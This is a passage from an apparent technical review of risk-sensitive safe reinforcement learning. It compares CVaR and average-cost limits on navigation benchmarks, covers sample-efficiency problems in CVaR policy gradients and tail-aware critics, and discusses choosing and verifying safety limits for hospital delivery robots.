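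### Frequent, well-rewarded safe episodes

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail without losing return only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

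To test the idea within a single task, the researchers varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They used one seed and kept everything else the same.

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

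More hazards generally meant a worse tail, but the agent wasn't tail-safe even with one hazard. The low penalty on cost probably contributed. It stayed at 0.06 throughout, so 100 units of cost counted for no more than 6 units of reward, which is small compared with the 27 the agent earned. The test therefore shows how an agent trained under one lenient penalty responds to more hazards, but not whether a higher penalty would have produced a safe policy with one or four hazards.

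Part of the suggestion is true by arithmetic. If CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the budget, at least 90% of episodes must be safe, and if the average return is also high, those episodes will nearly always be well rewarded. The converse is false, because in the row with two hazards 94% of episodes were safe but the rest were terrible. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association. So far it mainly describes agents after training. It would be more useful if researchers could measure it early in training and use it to predict which tasks will be controllable.

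### Why the two studies disagree

On PointGoal1, which appears in both studies, the separately trained agent with a limit on excess had a return of 23.3 and an average cost of 1.9. Its CVaR was therefore at most ten times that average, or about 19. This agent was tail-safe, and its return was only about 9% below those of the best standard methods in the other study, which had a CVaR of 110 or more. So an agent can have both a safe tail and a good return in crowded navigation.

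The same calculation is possible for the other navigation tasks that the studies share. The table compares Tetteh and Fleming's safest standard method with Moghimi and Ávila Pires's separately trained agent.

| Task | Safest standard method: CVaR | Return | Agent with limit on excess: CVaR | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 110 | 25.7 | at most 19 | 23.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 297 | 5.5 | about 56 | 8.4 |
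| PointButton1 | 242 | 7.0 | 20 to 33 | 8.9 |
| CarButton1 | 331 | −0.3 | 17 to 36 | 3.9 |
| PointPush1 | 76 | 0.0 | at most 19 | 10.8 |

The bounds are calculated from all five seeds pooled, while Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if every seed is safe. Pooling could hide one unsafe run, although average costs on PointGoal1 varied little between seeds. Neither study meets the safety budget on PointGoal2, where a CVaR of 56 is more than twice the budget.

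Training time is a more likely cause of the gap than the constraint alone. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained their agents for 3 million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained theirs for 1 million. Both studies ran SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on PointGoal1, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires used as a baseline. Its average cost was 24.2 and its return 16.5 in the longer runs, compared with 48 and 25.4 in the shorter ones. The longer runs met the average limit, apparently by giving up return that the shorter runs had earned unsafely. Tetteh and Fleming also tried penalties on the tail and agents that could see their remaining budget, so the constraint alone can't explain the gap. Differences in settings may have contributed.

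The discount factor may matter too. OQ-SAC used 0.99, so a cost 500 steps ahead counted for 0.7% of its full value. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used 0.999 for navigation, which raises that to 61%. An agent that gives barely any weight to costs in the second half of an episode will struggle to control the total cost. However, when they tried higher discount factors on the older methods, the default settings usually worked best. The critics in their method also learn from ten steps of experience at a time, which passes information about distant harm back to earlier decisions faster. Neither study separates these influences.

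*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) tests a simplified version of CarGoal1 with a fixed layout and 169 safe states. One controller pursues the goal, while an emergency controller tries to maximise the long-run chance of never leaving the safe states. The emergency controller can choose a "shield" mode, which blocks any hazardous move. Over 100 seeds, the trained policies had no chance of a violation. Two competing methods had the same shield available and still violated the limit often, so having a safe action isn't enough if training doesn't teach the agent to use it. However, the result depends on the shield, and an agent in the full benchmark has nothing like it.

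### Would a tighter average budget do as well?

If an average limit of 25 leaves a bad tail, the simplest remedy is to lower the limit. A limit of 2.5 would certainly be low enough, but a smaller cut may work in practice. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents with average limits of 0, 5, 15 and 25, so these agents can be compared with their risk-sensitive ones.

| Agent | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 average cost | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 average cost |
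|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, average limit of 5 | 35.5 | 5.6 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Plain, average limit of 15 | 36.7 | 21.1 | 27.9 | 17.2 |
| Flexible, no excess over 25 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 25.4 | 12.0 |
| Separate, no excess over 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 23.3 | 1.9 |

The plain agent doesn't observe its remaining budget, yet with a limit of 5 on average cost, it had a higher return and a lower average cost than the flexible risk-sensitive agent on both tasks. The paper doesn't report the plain agent's tail costs. On CarGoal1, its CVaR, the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes, could be as high as 56. It would be tail-safe if its CVaR were less than about 4.5 times its average cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results, that ratio ranges from about 2.3 to 10, so the plain agent may or may not be tail-safe.

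On harder tasks, the plain agent couldn't learn under such a tight limit. Its return was −0.4 on PointGoal2 and 0.7 on CarGoal2, and it still exceeded the limit, with average costs of 15.4 and 9.9. When it could see its remaining budget, its returns rose to 6.0 and 9.3 and its average costs fell to 5.4 and 6.3, even though in theory this information is useless under an average limit. The CarGoal2 result is close to that of the separately trained risk-sensitive agent, which had a return of 10.4 at an average cost of 6.7. On PointPush2, the agent with an average limit of 5 did better, with a return of 8.1 at a cost of 6.3, while the flexible risk-sensitive agent with a budget of 15 had a return of 5.5 at a cost of 5.5.

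At similar average cost, neither constraint consistently gives a higher return. In theory, the best policy under the average limit earns at least as much as the risk-sensitive one, because the limit allows every policy with that average cost, including the risk-sensitive one. The case for a risk-sensitive constraint therefore depends on whether it lowers costs in the worst episodes at the same return, and the published results don't allow that comparison.

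Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail under tighter average limits, but only on two locomotion tasks and with one seed. On HalfCheetah, SAC with an average limit of 10 had a CVaR of zero and a return of 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. On Hopper, SAC and PPO with a limit of 5 also had a CVaR of zero, and their returns of 1,000 and 1,319 were above OQ-SAC's 877. PPO found no tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah at any limit tested.

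Lowering the budget helps only if the training method can meet it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires retrained Sauté RL, which aims to enforce a hard budget, with a budget of 5 instead of 25. Average cost fell on all 22 tasks but stayed above 5 on all 16 navigation tasks. Return mostly stayed the same or fell.

The results at a budget of zero show how much of the variation comes from training. Cost can't be negative, so the excess over zero is the cost itself, and the two constraints are the same. Yet on CarGoal1 the flexible agent's return was 26.2 with the limit on excess and 4.5 with the limit on the average. The separately trained agents had returns of 9.6 and 7.5, and the plain agent −0.1. On PointCircle1, returns on this same zero-budget problem ranged from 16.0 to 50.8. Differences this large make the gap of 0.7 between the two flexible agents on CarGoal1 at a budget of 25 an unreliable estimate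 of how much caution reduces return.

### Why strict limits can raise ordinary scores

Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that several methods with stricter constraints have scored better on the standard benchmarks, which measure only averages. A stricter limit can't raise the best possible return, so the improvement must come from the scoring or the training.

Scoring explains part of the difference. The usual comparison excludes methods with an average cost above 25, then ranks the rest by return. An agent that aims for an average of exactly 25 will often land slightly above it. The plain agent did so on 11 of the 16 navigation tasks, while the flexible risk-sensitive agent never did. Under this scoring, staying safely below the limit can help a method's ranking more than a few extra points of return.

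Some of the improvement is real, however. On CarCircle1, the flexible agent with a limit on excess had a slightly higher return than the one with an average limit (22.6 against 22.2) and a far lower average cost (8.1 against 33.5). Moghimi and Ávila Pires think training on many budgets gives the agent more varied experience. On CarGoal1, this training raised the return of the agent with a limit on excess from 30.1 to 33.3 but lowered that of the agent with an average limit from 36.8 to 34.0.

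The flexible agent may have done worse with an average limit because it sees the remaining budget but not the original one. Suppose one robot started with 25 and has used 20, while another started with 5 and has used none, so both see 5. Under a hard budget they should act alike, because both can cause 5 more units of harm. Under an average limit they should act differently, because the weight given to harm depends on the original budget, but they can't tell which budget they started with. If this is why the flexible agent did worse, it was a weak baseline for its risk-sensitive counterpart. On CarGoal1, the flexible risk-sensitive agent earned 2% less than the flexible agent with an average limit, but 9.5% less than the separately trained agent with an average limit, which earned 36.8.

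On CarGoal1, the flexible risk-sensitive agent earned 33.3 and the best of the seven baselines earned 22.3. But the plain agent, with the same kind of critics and an ordinary average limit, earned 36.7, so the risk-sensitive constraint can't be responsible for the lead over older methods. Moghimi and Ávila Pires included the plain agent to separate the effect of their constraint from that of standard improvements such as better critics.

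Separate budgets for different harms also raised scores. On CarGoal2, an agent with a budget of 15 each for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases moving scored 14.2 at a total average cost of 12.5. An agent with a single budget scored 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. Relaxing one budget mostly increased the harm it limited, so an operator could allow more time in hazards without much more contact with vases.

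### A matched experiment

To settle whether a tail limit beats a tighter average limit, researchers would need to train the same agent separately under each and compare returns at equal CVaR. Every version should receive both the original and remaining budgets as inputs, and use the same critics, discount factor and number of training steps. The comparison could include average limits from 2.5 to 25 in small steps, a direct CVaR limit and the limit on excess. The researchers would choose the best average limit using one set of test episodes and measure its tail on another, since picking the luckiest of ten settings would make it look safer than it is.

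Training each version for 1 million and 3 million steps would show how much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from training time. Runs with a budget of zero would serve as a control, because any gap between constraints in those runs must come from training. Some tasks should let the agent change course as its budget runs down, since a tail limit should have its largest advantage there.

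A first answer may not require any new training, because Moghimi and Ávila Pires have already tested agents with average-cost limits of 5 and 15 on thousands of episodes. If they kept each episode's cost, they could average the highest tenth and see whether the plain agent that earned 35.5 on CarGoal1 was tail-safe.

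## Whether rare harm can be learned from limited data

An agent trained with the right tail objective can still end up with a worse tail than an agent trained without one. Bad episodes are rare, so a method that learns only from them has little data. Some methods also make systematic errors that more data won't correct.

### Where the episodes go

A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes and then changes the policy's parameters θ slightly. The basic method for maximising the CVaR of the return, which dates from 2015, uses the update

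$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q\}\,(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes in the batch, $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\hat q$ is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α of the batch. The sum over $t$ is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely, and the factors in front of it set how far to move in that direction.

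The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q\}$ is zero for every episode with a return above $\hat q$, so the method discards those episodes, even one in which the agent happens to find an excellent safe route. At α = 0.1, a batch of 400 episodes leaves about 40 to learn from. Their weights $R_i-\hat q$ are all zero or negative, so the method can only make the actions in bad episodes less likely.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) say in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α. The loss is smaller when the agent maximises average return under a CVaR limit on cost, because the return part of the update still uses every episode. But the cost part weights each episode by how far its cost exceeds the threshold, so the agent still learns about harm from only about one episode in ten. In most of the experiments below, the agent maximises the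 CVaR of the return, which is the case where the loss is greatest.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues showed that the basic method can also stop learning altogether. In their test maze, the agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has the higher average return, but in its worst 5% of episodes the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long route is better at α = 0.05.

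Early in training, the agent mostly wanders until it has lost all 32 points. Suppose a quarter of episodes end this way and none does worse. Then $\hat q$ is −32. The indicator removes every episode that did better, and the remaining episodes have weight $R_i-\hat q=0$, so the update is zero. The policy doesn't change, and the next batch looks the same. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They say a policy has a *tail barrier* of width β if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return.

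When β is greater than α, training can escape only if a lucky batch contains so few of these identical episodes that $\hat q$ rises above them. They prove that the chance of this happening within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, an update would get past the barrier only if its batch happened to have fewer than 20 such episodes, when the expected number is 100. The chance of this happening even once in a million updates is at most about one in 80 million. Larger batches make the problem worse because the share of such episodes varies less from batch to batch. With 40 episodes per batch, about one update in 7,000 would get past the barrier.

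In the maze experiment, the basic method took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues' remedy had two parts:

- *Soft risk* starts training at α = 1, which is risk-neutral, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. Good episodes therefore count early on.
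- A *sampler* learns which conditions lead to bad episodes and generates more of them. In the maze, it made the guard appear more often and charge more. The update then reweights the episodes to correct for this.

With soft risk alone, the agent learned the short route because early training was too close to risk-neutral. With the sampler alone, it failed to learn from successful episodes. With both, it learned the long route.

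Another test used a car that follows an erratic driver, who brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, the combined method's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the alternatives'. The basic CVaR method did worse on CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, even though it optimised only CVaR. Poor learning can also look like excessive caution. In a third task, managing computer servers, the basic method kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand peaked.

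The sampler works only if engineers can control the training conditions. They can do this in a simulator, but not when the agent learns from past records or in a working hospital.

### Learning from the good episodes too

Later methods try to use the discarded episodes without controlling the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks call for caution in only a few states. In a similar maze, the cautious route differs from the risk-neutral one mainly in the first move. Their policy is a mixture,

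$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi^{n}$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable one and $w(s)$ is the probability of using the adjustable one in state $s$. The risk-neutral part learns from every stored episode. The CVaR update trains only $\pi'$ and $w$. Because the risk-neutral part already reaches the target, far fewer episodes end with the same low return, and the barrier disappears.

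In the maze at α = 0.1, with 50 episodes per batch, the mixture learned the cautious route, while the basic method learned nothing useful. However, the researchers gave the mixture a ready-made risk-neutral policy for this test. In two simulated running tasks, it had to learn the risk-neutral policy too. There α was 0.2 and each batch had 15 episodes, so the basic method learned from about three episodes per batch and its robots barely left the starting point. The mixture's robots correctly ran away from the region with unpredictable rewards. The mixture is less suitable for tasks that require caution almost everywhere.

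Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, instead use the fact that CVaR is an average of VaRs. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\big],$$

where ω is between 0 and 1 and $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and α. The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR, but the VaR term has a step-by-step update that can use all the data. A network predicts the quantiles of future return from each state. In the simplest version, at level $u$, an action gets a score of $u$ if things turn out at least as well as the predicted quantile and $u-1$ if they turn out worse. At level 0.1 these scores are +0.1 and −0.9. Bad outcomes still count nine times as much, but good ones now count for something.

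With 20 episodes per batch and ten seeds, this method reliably learned the cautious route in the maze, while the basic method again failed. Return capping, which stops rewarding the agent once its total reaches a cap, found that route with only some seeds. In a simulated moon landing at α = 0.2, only the new method almost always avoided the side with unpredictable rewards, and the 2024 mixture improved only slightly on the basic method. Luo and Delage leave open whether the VaR updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Designers can reduce ω to zero during training, which leaves the basic method's convergence properties unchanged.

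Another approach keeps the learning rule and spends the training samples better. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, use "budget" to mean the number of these samples, not a limit on harm. Their agent applies CVaR at every step, so its objective is the nested kind, not the CVaR of a whole episode. For each state and action it estimates a threshold $y$, and a sampled loss $x$ above the threshold gives the target

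$$y+\frac{x-y}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1 this equals $10x-9y$, so setting the threshold one unit too low raises the target by nine. The error then spreads to the values of earlier states.

Their controller limits such errors in three ways. It reduces the step size for each action in each state as the agent tries that action there more often. It tries all actions about equally for the first 60% of training, then mostly the best ones. It also averages several recent targets instead of using only the last. On a Bitcoin trading task with 27 states and six actions, these changes reduced the average error in the agent's value equation from 1.22 to 0.19. In later trading, the largest fall from a peak was 6.5%, compared with 17.8% for the same method with fixed settings.

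The 856,000 training samples came from 400 passes through the same 2,140 daily market changes, and the 85% figure measures how well the agent fits that record. An agent can't learn about a kind of crash that the record doesn't contain, however efficiently it uses its samples.

### Critics that predict the tail of cost

A *distributional critic* is a network that predicts the whole distribution of future cost from a given state and action. It learns from every step of every episode, including episodes that end well. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) added one to soft actor-critic to create worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Despite its name, the method limits CVaR rather than the worst case.

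The WCSAC critic predicts only a mean $Q(s,a)$ and a variance $V(s,a)$, and assumes that future cost follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. CVaR then has a simple formula,

$$\Gamma(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V(s,a)},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At α = 0.1, this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The Lagrange multiplier then responds to Γ instead of to average cost.

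The formula can be wrong even if the mean and variance are exactly right. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has a cost of 35 on a tenth of shifts and zero on the rest. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 35, which is over budget, but its mean is 3.5 and its standard deviation is 10.5, so the formula gives 21.9 and the policy passes. Another policy has a cost of 100 on 2% of shifts and zero on the rest. Its CVaR is 20, which is within budget, but the formula gives 26.6 and the policy fails. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 can be as high as the mean plus three standard deviations.

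The Gaussian critic came from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which acknowledges that a normal distribution has a single peak and a light tail. The paper accepts this because the formula is quick to compute and no loss in its tasks can be worse than a collision. In a later journal article, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues also tried a critic that predicts quantiles. They found that the Gaussian version may underestimate cost and that the quantile version behaves more cautiously.

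A more flexible critic can still be wrong, and WCSAC uses the critic's estimate to set the penalty. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent breaks the limit. The designer can use measured episode costs instead, but data are then scarce again, because ten recent episodes include only one from the worst tenth.

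### Future cost and whole-episode cost

Even a perfect critic predicts the tail of the cost still to come from one state, which Tetteh and Fleming warn is not interchangeable with the tail of whole-episode cost. WCSAC requires the tail of the remaining cost to be within the budget at every step, which can be too lenient. Suppose the budget is 25, and a robot has already caused 20 units of harm and will certainly cause 10 more. The robot meets the requirement because 10 is less than 25, but the episode's total cost will be 30.

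It can also be too strict. In the earlier example of a tray that may come loose and fall on someone, the CVaR of cost over the whole shift is only 10, but once the tray is loose, the CVaR of future cost is 100, four times the budget. Discounting adds another difference.

A related shortcut is to choose, at each step, the action with the best CVaR from then on. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples in which this produces a policy optimal for neither whole-episode nor nested CVaR. In their moon-landing test at α = 0.1, an agent trained this way didn't learn a reasonable policy. These problems may also have contributed to the failure of tail-aware critics on the navigation tasks described above.

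### Pessimism that prevents discovery

An agent that expects the worst of unfamiliar actions avoids them, so it never collects the data that would correct its expectations. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by adding costs to the guarded maze. The long route always costs 4, while the short route costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The budget is 5 and α is 0.05, so only the long route meets the CVaR limit.

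WCSAC learned the long route with six of ten seeds when the chance of a guard was 15%, but with only three when it was 10%. The agents trained with the other seeds got stuck and took neither route to the goal, probably because their critics overestimated the cost of the long one.

McCarthy and colleagues' method, *optimistic risk-averse actor-critic* (ORAC), trains several critics from different random starting points. Where the critics have seen plenty of data they tend to agree, so disagreement between them is a sign of ignorance. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards higher values of

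$$\big(\bar Q_R+\beta_R\sigma_R\big)-\lambda\,\big(\bar Q_C-\beta_C\sigma_C\big).$$

$\bar Q_R$ is the critics' average prediction of return and $\bar Q_C$ their average prediction of the CVaR of cost. The σ terms measure how much the critics disagree, and the β terms here set the degree of optimism. The agent is therefore optimistic about actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned, but still counts the tail risk that comes from chance. The policy it eventually uses is trained without this bonus. ORAC learned the long route with all ten seeds when the chance of a guard was 15%, and with eight when it was 10%.

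The results on larger tasks are less clear. In the table below, the cost limit is 10 for the worst quarter of episodes on the two navigation tasks, and 720 for the worst twentieth on CityLearn, which simulates a building's energy supply with occasional power cuts. The first agent in each group has the same limit, but on average cost.

| Task | Agent | Return | Average cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
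| PointGoal1 | average limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | average limit | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn | average limit | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| | WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

ORAC's return is higher than WCSAC's on all three tasks, but on the navigation tasks the gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. Both methods have far better tails than the agent with an average limit. But that agent exceeded its limit on every task, so the table doesn't show how a well-trained agent of this kind would compare.

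Optimistic exploration can reduce the total number of accidents by helping an agent learn faster, although McCarthy and colleagues don't claim that exploration with ORAC is safe. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, used an earlier form of optimism that treats the worst $c/\sqrt{n}$ share of an action's predicted outcomes as if they were the best possible, where $n$ is how often the agent has tried the action. With $c$ = 0.5, this replaces the worst 10% of predicted outcomes after 25 tries and the worst 1% after 2,500. Compared with ordinary random exploration, the method reduced the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar in a diabetes simulator from 11.2% to 4.2% for one simulated patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third.

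### Is a well-estimated average better?

Supporters of average limits can argue that a good estimate of the average may protect people better than a bad estimate of the tail. The driving test and the speed-limit tasks support this argument. The risk-neutral agent had a better CVaR than the basic CVaR agent in the driving test, and some agents with tightened average limits became tail-safe in the speed-limit tasks. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also ran WCSAC at α = 0.9, which is almost risk-neutral, because that setting had given the best reward and cost. This choice is weak evidence if the costs were averages, as they usually are in such comparisons, because an almost risk-neutral agent should do well on averages.

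How much easier the average is to estimate than CVaR depends on how the harm is distributed. If episode cost is normally distributed, estimating CVaR at α = 0.1 as precisely as the average takes about 3.7 times as many episodes. But for the earlier robot that crashes on 3% of shifts, CVaR is ten times the average, and both estimates come from the same count of crashes. After 100 shifts, each has a standard error of about 57% of its value. When nearly all the harm comes from rare events, which is when people worry most about the tail, the average is little easier to estimate than CVaR.

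The reply does not apply to the guarded maze. With a 10% chance of a guard, the short route has a lower average cost than the long route (3.8 versus 4) and a higher return. A limit on average cost would therefore never make the long route the better choice, however much data the agent had. WCSAC did find the long route with three of ten seeds.

Researchers would need to vary the amount of training data in the matched experiment proposed earlier to learn how often poor estimates outweigh the benefit of a better objective. They could train agents with tightened average limits and agents with CVaR limits on, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 episodes, then compare their true CVaR at equal return. If the risk-neutral reply is right, the agents with average limits should do better when data are scarce, and those with CVaR limits should overtake them only with more data, if at all.

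Experiments should also vary how rare the harm is. The maze is useful for this because researchers can calculate each route's CVaR exactly, so a wrong choice must come from the learning method. Even with a 1% chance of a guard, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 5.6, just over the budget, so the long route is still the right choice. But the agent would see evidence of this risk on only about one in a hundred trips along the short route.

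## Putting a learned controller into service

A hospital that buys a delivery robot must specify what counts as harm, whose harm the safety limit covers, how much of the tail of bad outcomes to restrict, and whether the limit applies to each robot or to the whole fleet. It must then determine whether the robot complies from a limited number of test runs.

### What counts as cost

In a simulator, the program can compute the exact distance between the robot and every person. A real robot needs a way to measure harm. *SEVI* (2026), which concerns robot arms that learn by handling real objects, lists force thresholds, keep-out regions and annotations of failures as possible sources of the cost signal. Each of these misses some harms. For example, a force sensor won't register a visitor who trips while stepping out of the robot's way, so limiting the measured cost won't protect that visitor.

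A controller can meet a strict cost limit and still be unsafe if the cost is poorly defined. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* simulates a robot in an arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The robot incurs one unit of cost for each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the run. One method that limits average cost averaged 3.5 units, well below the budget of 10 used by the paper's own method, but it collided in 36% of runs.

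Under this definition, a collision keeps the total cost low because it stops the cost from accumulating. A robot that drives into a cylinder may incur two or three units, fewer than a robot that edges safely past a row of cylinders. If each collision had added 100 units, the method's average would have been at least 36, far over that budget.

### One clinic or a thousand

Suppose a manufacturer runs robots in 1,000 clinics, each with one shift a day, and can install either of two controllers. The steady controller causes 20 units of harm on every shift. The erratic one causes none on 95% of shifts and 200 on the other 5%. The budget is 25 and α is 0.1.

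| Controller | Average per shift | Worst tenth of one clinic's shifts | Worst tenth of days, averaged over the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Erratic, clinics independent | 10 | 100 | 12.4 |
| Erratic, all clinics hit on the same days | 10 | 100 | 100 |

If the clinics are independent, the manufacturer has good reason to choose the erratic controller. It does half as much harm on average, and it passes a CVaR limit on the fleet's daily average because good shifts in some clinics offset bad ones in others. However, it fails a CVaR limit on each clinic's shifts by a wide margin. A contract that requires "a CVaR of at most 25" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the limit applies to each clinic's shifts or to the fleet's daily average.

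The last row could describe a faulty software update that reaches every robot at once, in which case the size of the fleet gives no protection. Installing updates in a few clinics first helps, and does not require changing the training objective.

The choice of controller also depends on how often a person is near the robot and what kind of harm it does. A nurse who works 220 shifts a year beside a robot with the erratic controller averages about 10 units of harm a shift, and about 15 in the worst tenth of years. If the harm is crowding, which adds up in small amounts, the nurse is better off with that controller. A visitor who comes once also faces less harm on average with it, but has a one-in-twenty chance of 200 units and no later visits to bring the average down. If 200 units represents a broken hip, the nurse's harmless shifts don't make up for it either.

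### Matching the limit to the harm

An average limit suits small harms that happen often to the same people. A CVaR limit on each shift suits harms that vary widely in severity and fall on people who meet the robot only a few times. A hard budget makes sense when the limit has a physical or legal meaning, as long as each action uses little of the budget and the robot always has a safe alternative. One robot may need several of these. The hospital could set an average limit on minor crowding, a CVaR limit on contact force, and a hard limit on the weight on the robot's tray.

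*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that some settings require a bound on the probability of a serious failure before anyone may deploy a controller. A rule such as "at most one shift in 1,000 over budget" is a chance constraint, and an inspector can check it by counting shifts. The rule needs a separate limit on the size of any overrun.

The operator should choose α by considering how wrong past simulators have been and how many test episodes they can run, because a limit on a very small tail is hard to verify. An operator who is unsure of the budget can ask for a policy that accepts a new budget after training.

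### Events the model leaves out

Every risk measure used here gives more weight to some of the outcomes in a model or a set of records. At α = 0.1, CVaR can multiply an outcome's probability by up to ten, but it gives no weight to an outcome whose probability in the model is zero. Entropic risk and the worst case also exclude such outcomes.

Suppose the hospital's simulator has no fire drills. The robot may have learned to wait beside an emergency exit, where it is out of everyone's way. Its CVaR will look excellent at every α, and training with a smaller α won't teach it to wait elsewhere. Someone has to think of fire drills and either add them to the simulator or program the robot to clear the exit when the alarm sounds.

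A model may include events whose probability nobody knows well. Designers may know that a ward door opens on one trip in ten but not on which trips. This uncertainty is due to chance, and more data won't remove it. If they are also unsure whether the rate is 5% or 15%, that uncertainty is due to ignorance, which more data will reduce. Many risk-sensitive methods don't distinguish between the two. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* that their robot treats all uncertainty as chance because it takes its critic's predicted distribution as correct. They consider caution about ignorance vital for coping with real-world conditions that differ from training.

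Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply risk aversion only to uncertainty about which model of the world is correct. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models and updates it as data arrive. It takes the ordinary average over chance within each model, then applies CVaR across the models, so it plans for the average result under the least favourable models that remain plausible.

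They prove that the added pessimism shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. For a single decision, stated in terms of harm, the cautious estimate is typically about

$$\text{average harm}+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the harm and the fraction in front, as in the Gaussian critic's formula, is 1.755 at α = 0.1. Take the robot that crashes on 3% of shifts, with a harm of 100 each time. After 1,000 shifts the cautious estimate is about 3.9, and after 100,000 it is about 3.1, close to the true average of 3. The ordinary CVaR of the robot's harm is 30 however much data the hospital collects.

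Caution that fades in this way suits an operator who worries that the simulator is wrong, but not one who worries about the person under the robot on a bad shift, because people are injured just as often at a 3% risk whether it is measured well or poorly. The method also shares a drawback with nested measures, which is that pessimism accumulates in longer tasks because the agent applies CVaR again at every step, as if it faced a fresh draw of the model each time.

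The Bayesian approach partly solves the problem of unseen events. Wang and Zhou's agent starts as if it had already seen every listed next state once. With 100 possible next states, one that hasn't occurred in 900 trips gets a probability of 1 in 1,000. A state missing from the list still gets zero.

### How many test runs are enough

If an episode goes over budget with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 0.001, this falls below 5% at $n$ = 2,995. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 shifts without a violation, or 75 days at 40 shifts a day, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one shift in 1,000 goes over budget. If one shift does go over, it needs about 4,700 shifts in total. Even a robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing the 3,000-shift test with at least one violation.

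Looser limits take far fewer shifts to check. For a chance constraint at 10%, 29 clean shifts are enough. A hard budget can't be verified by any number of clean shifts. Even a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly 15 violations in a year of 14,600 shifts, so the evidence has to come from an analysis of what the robot can do.

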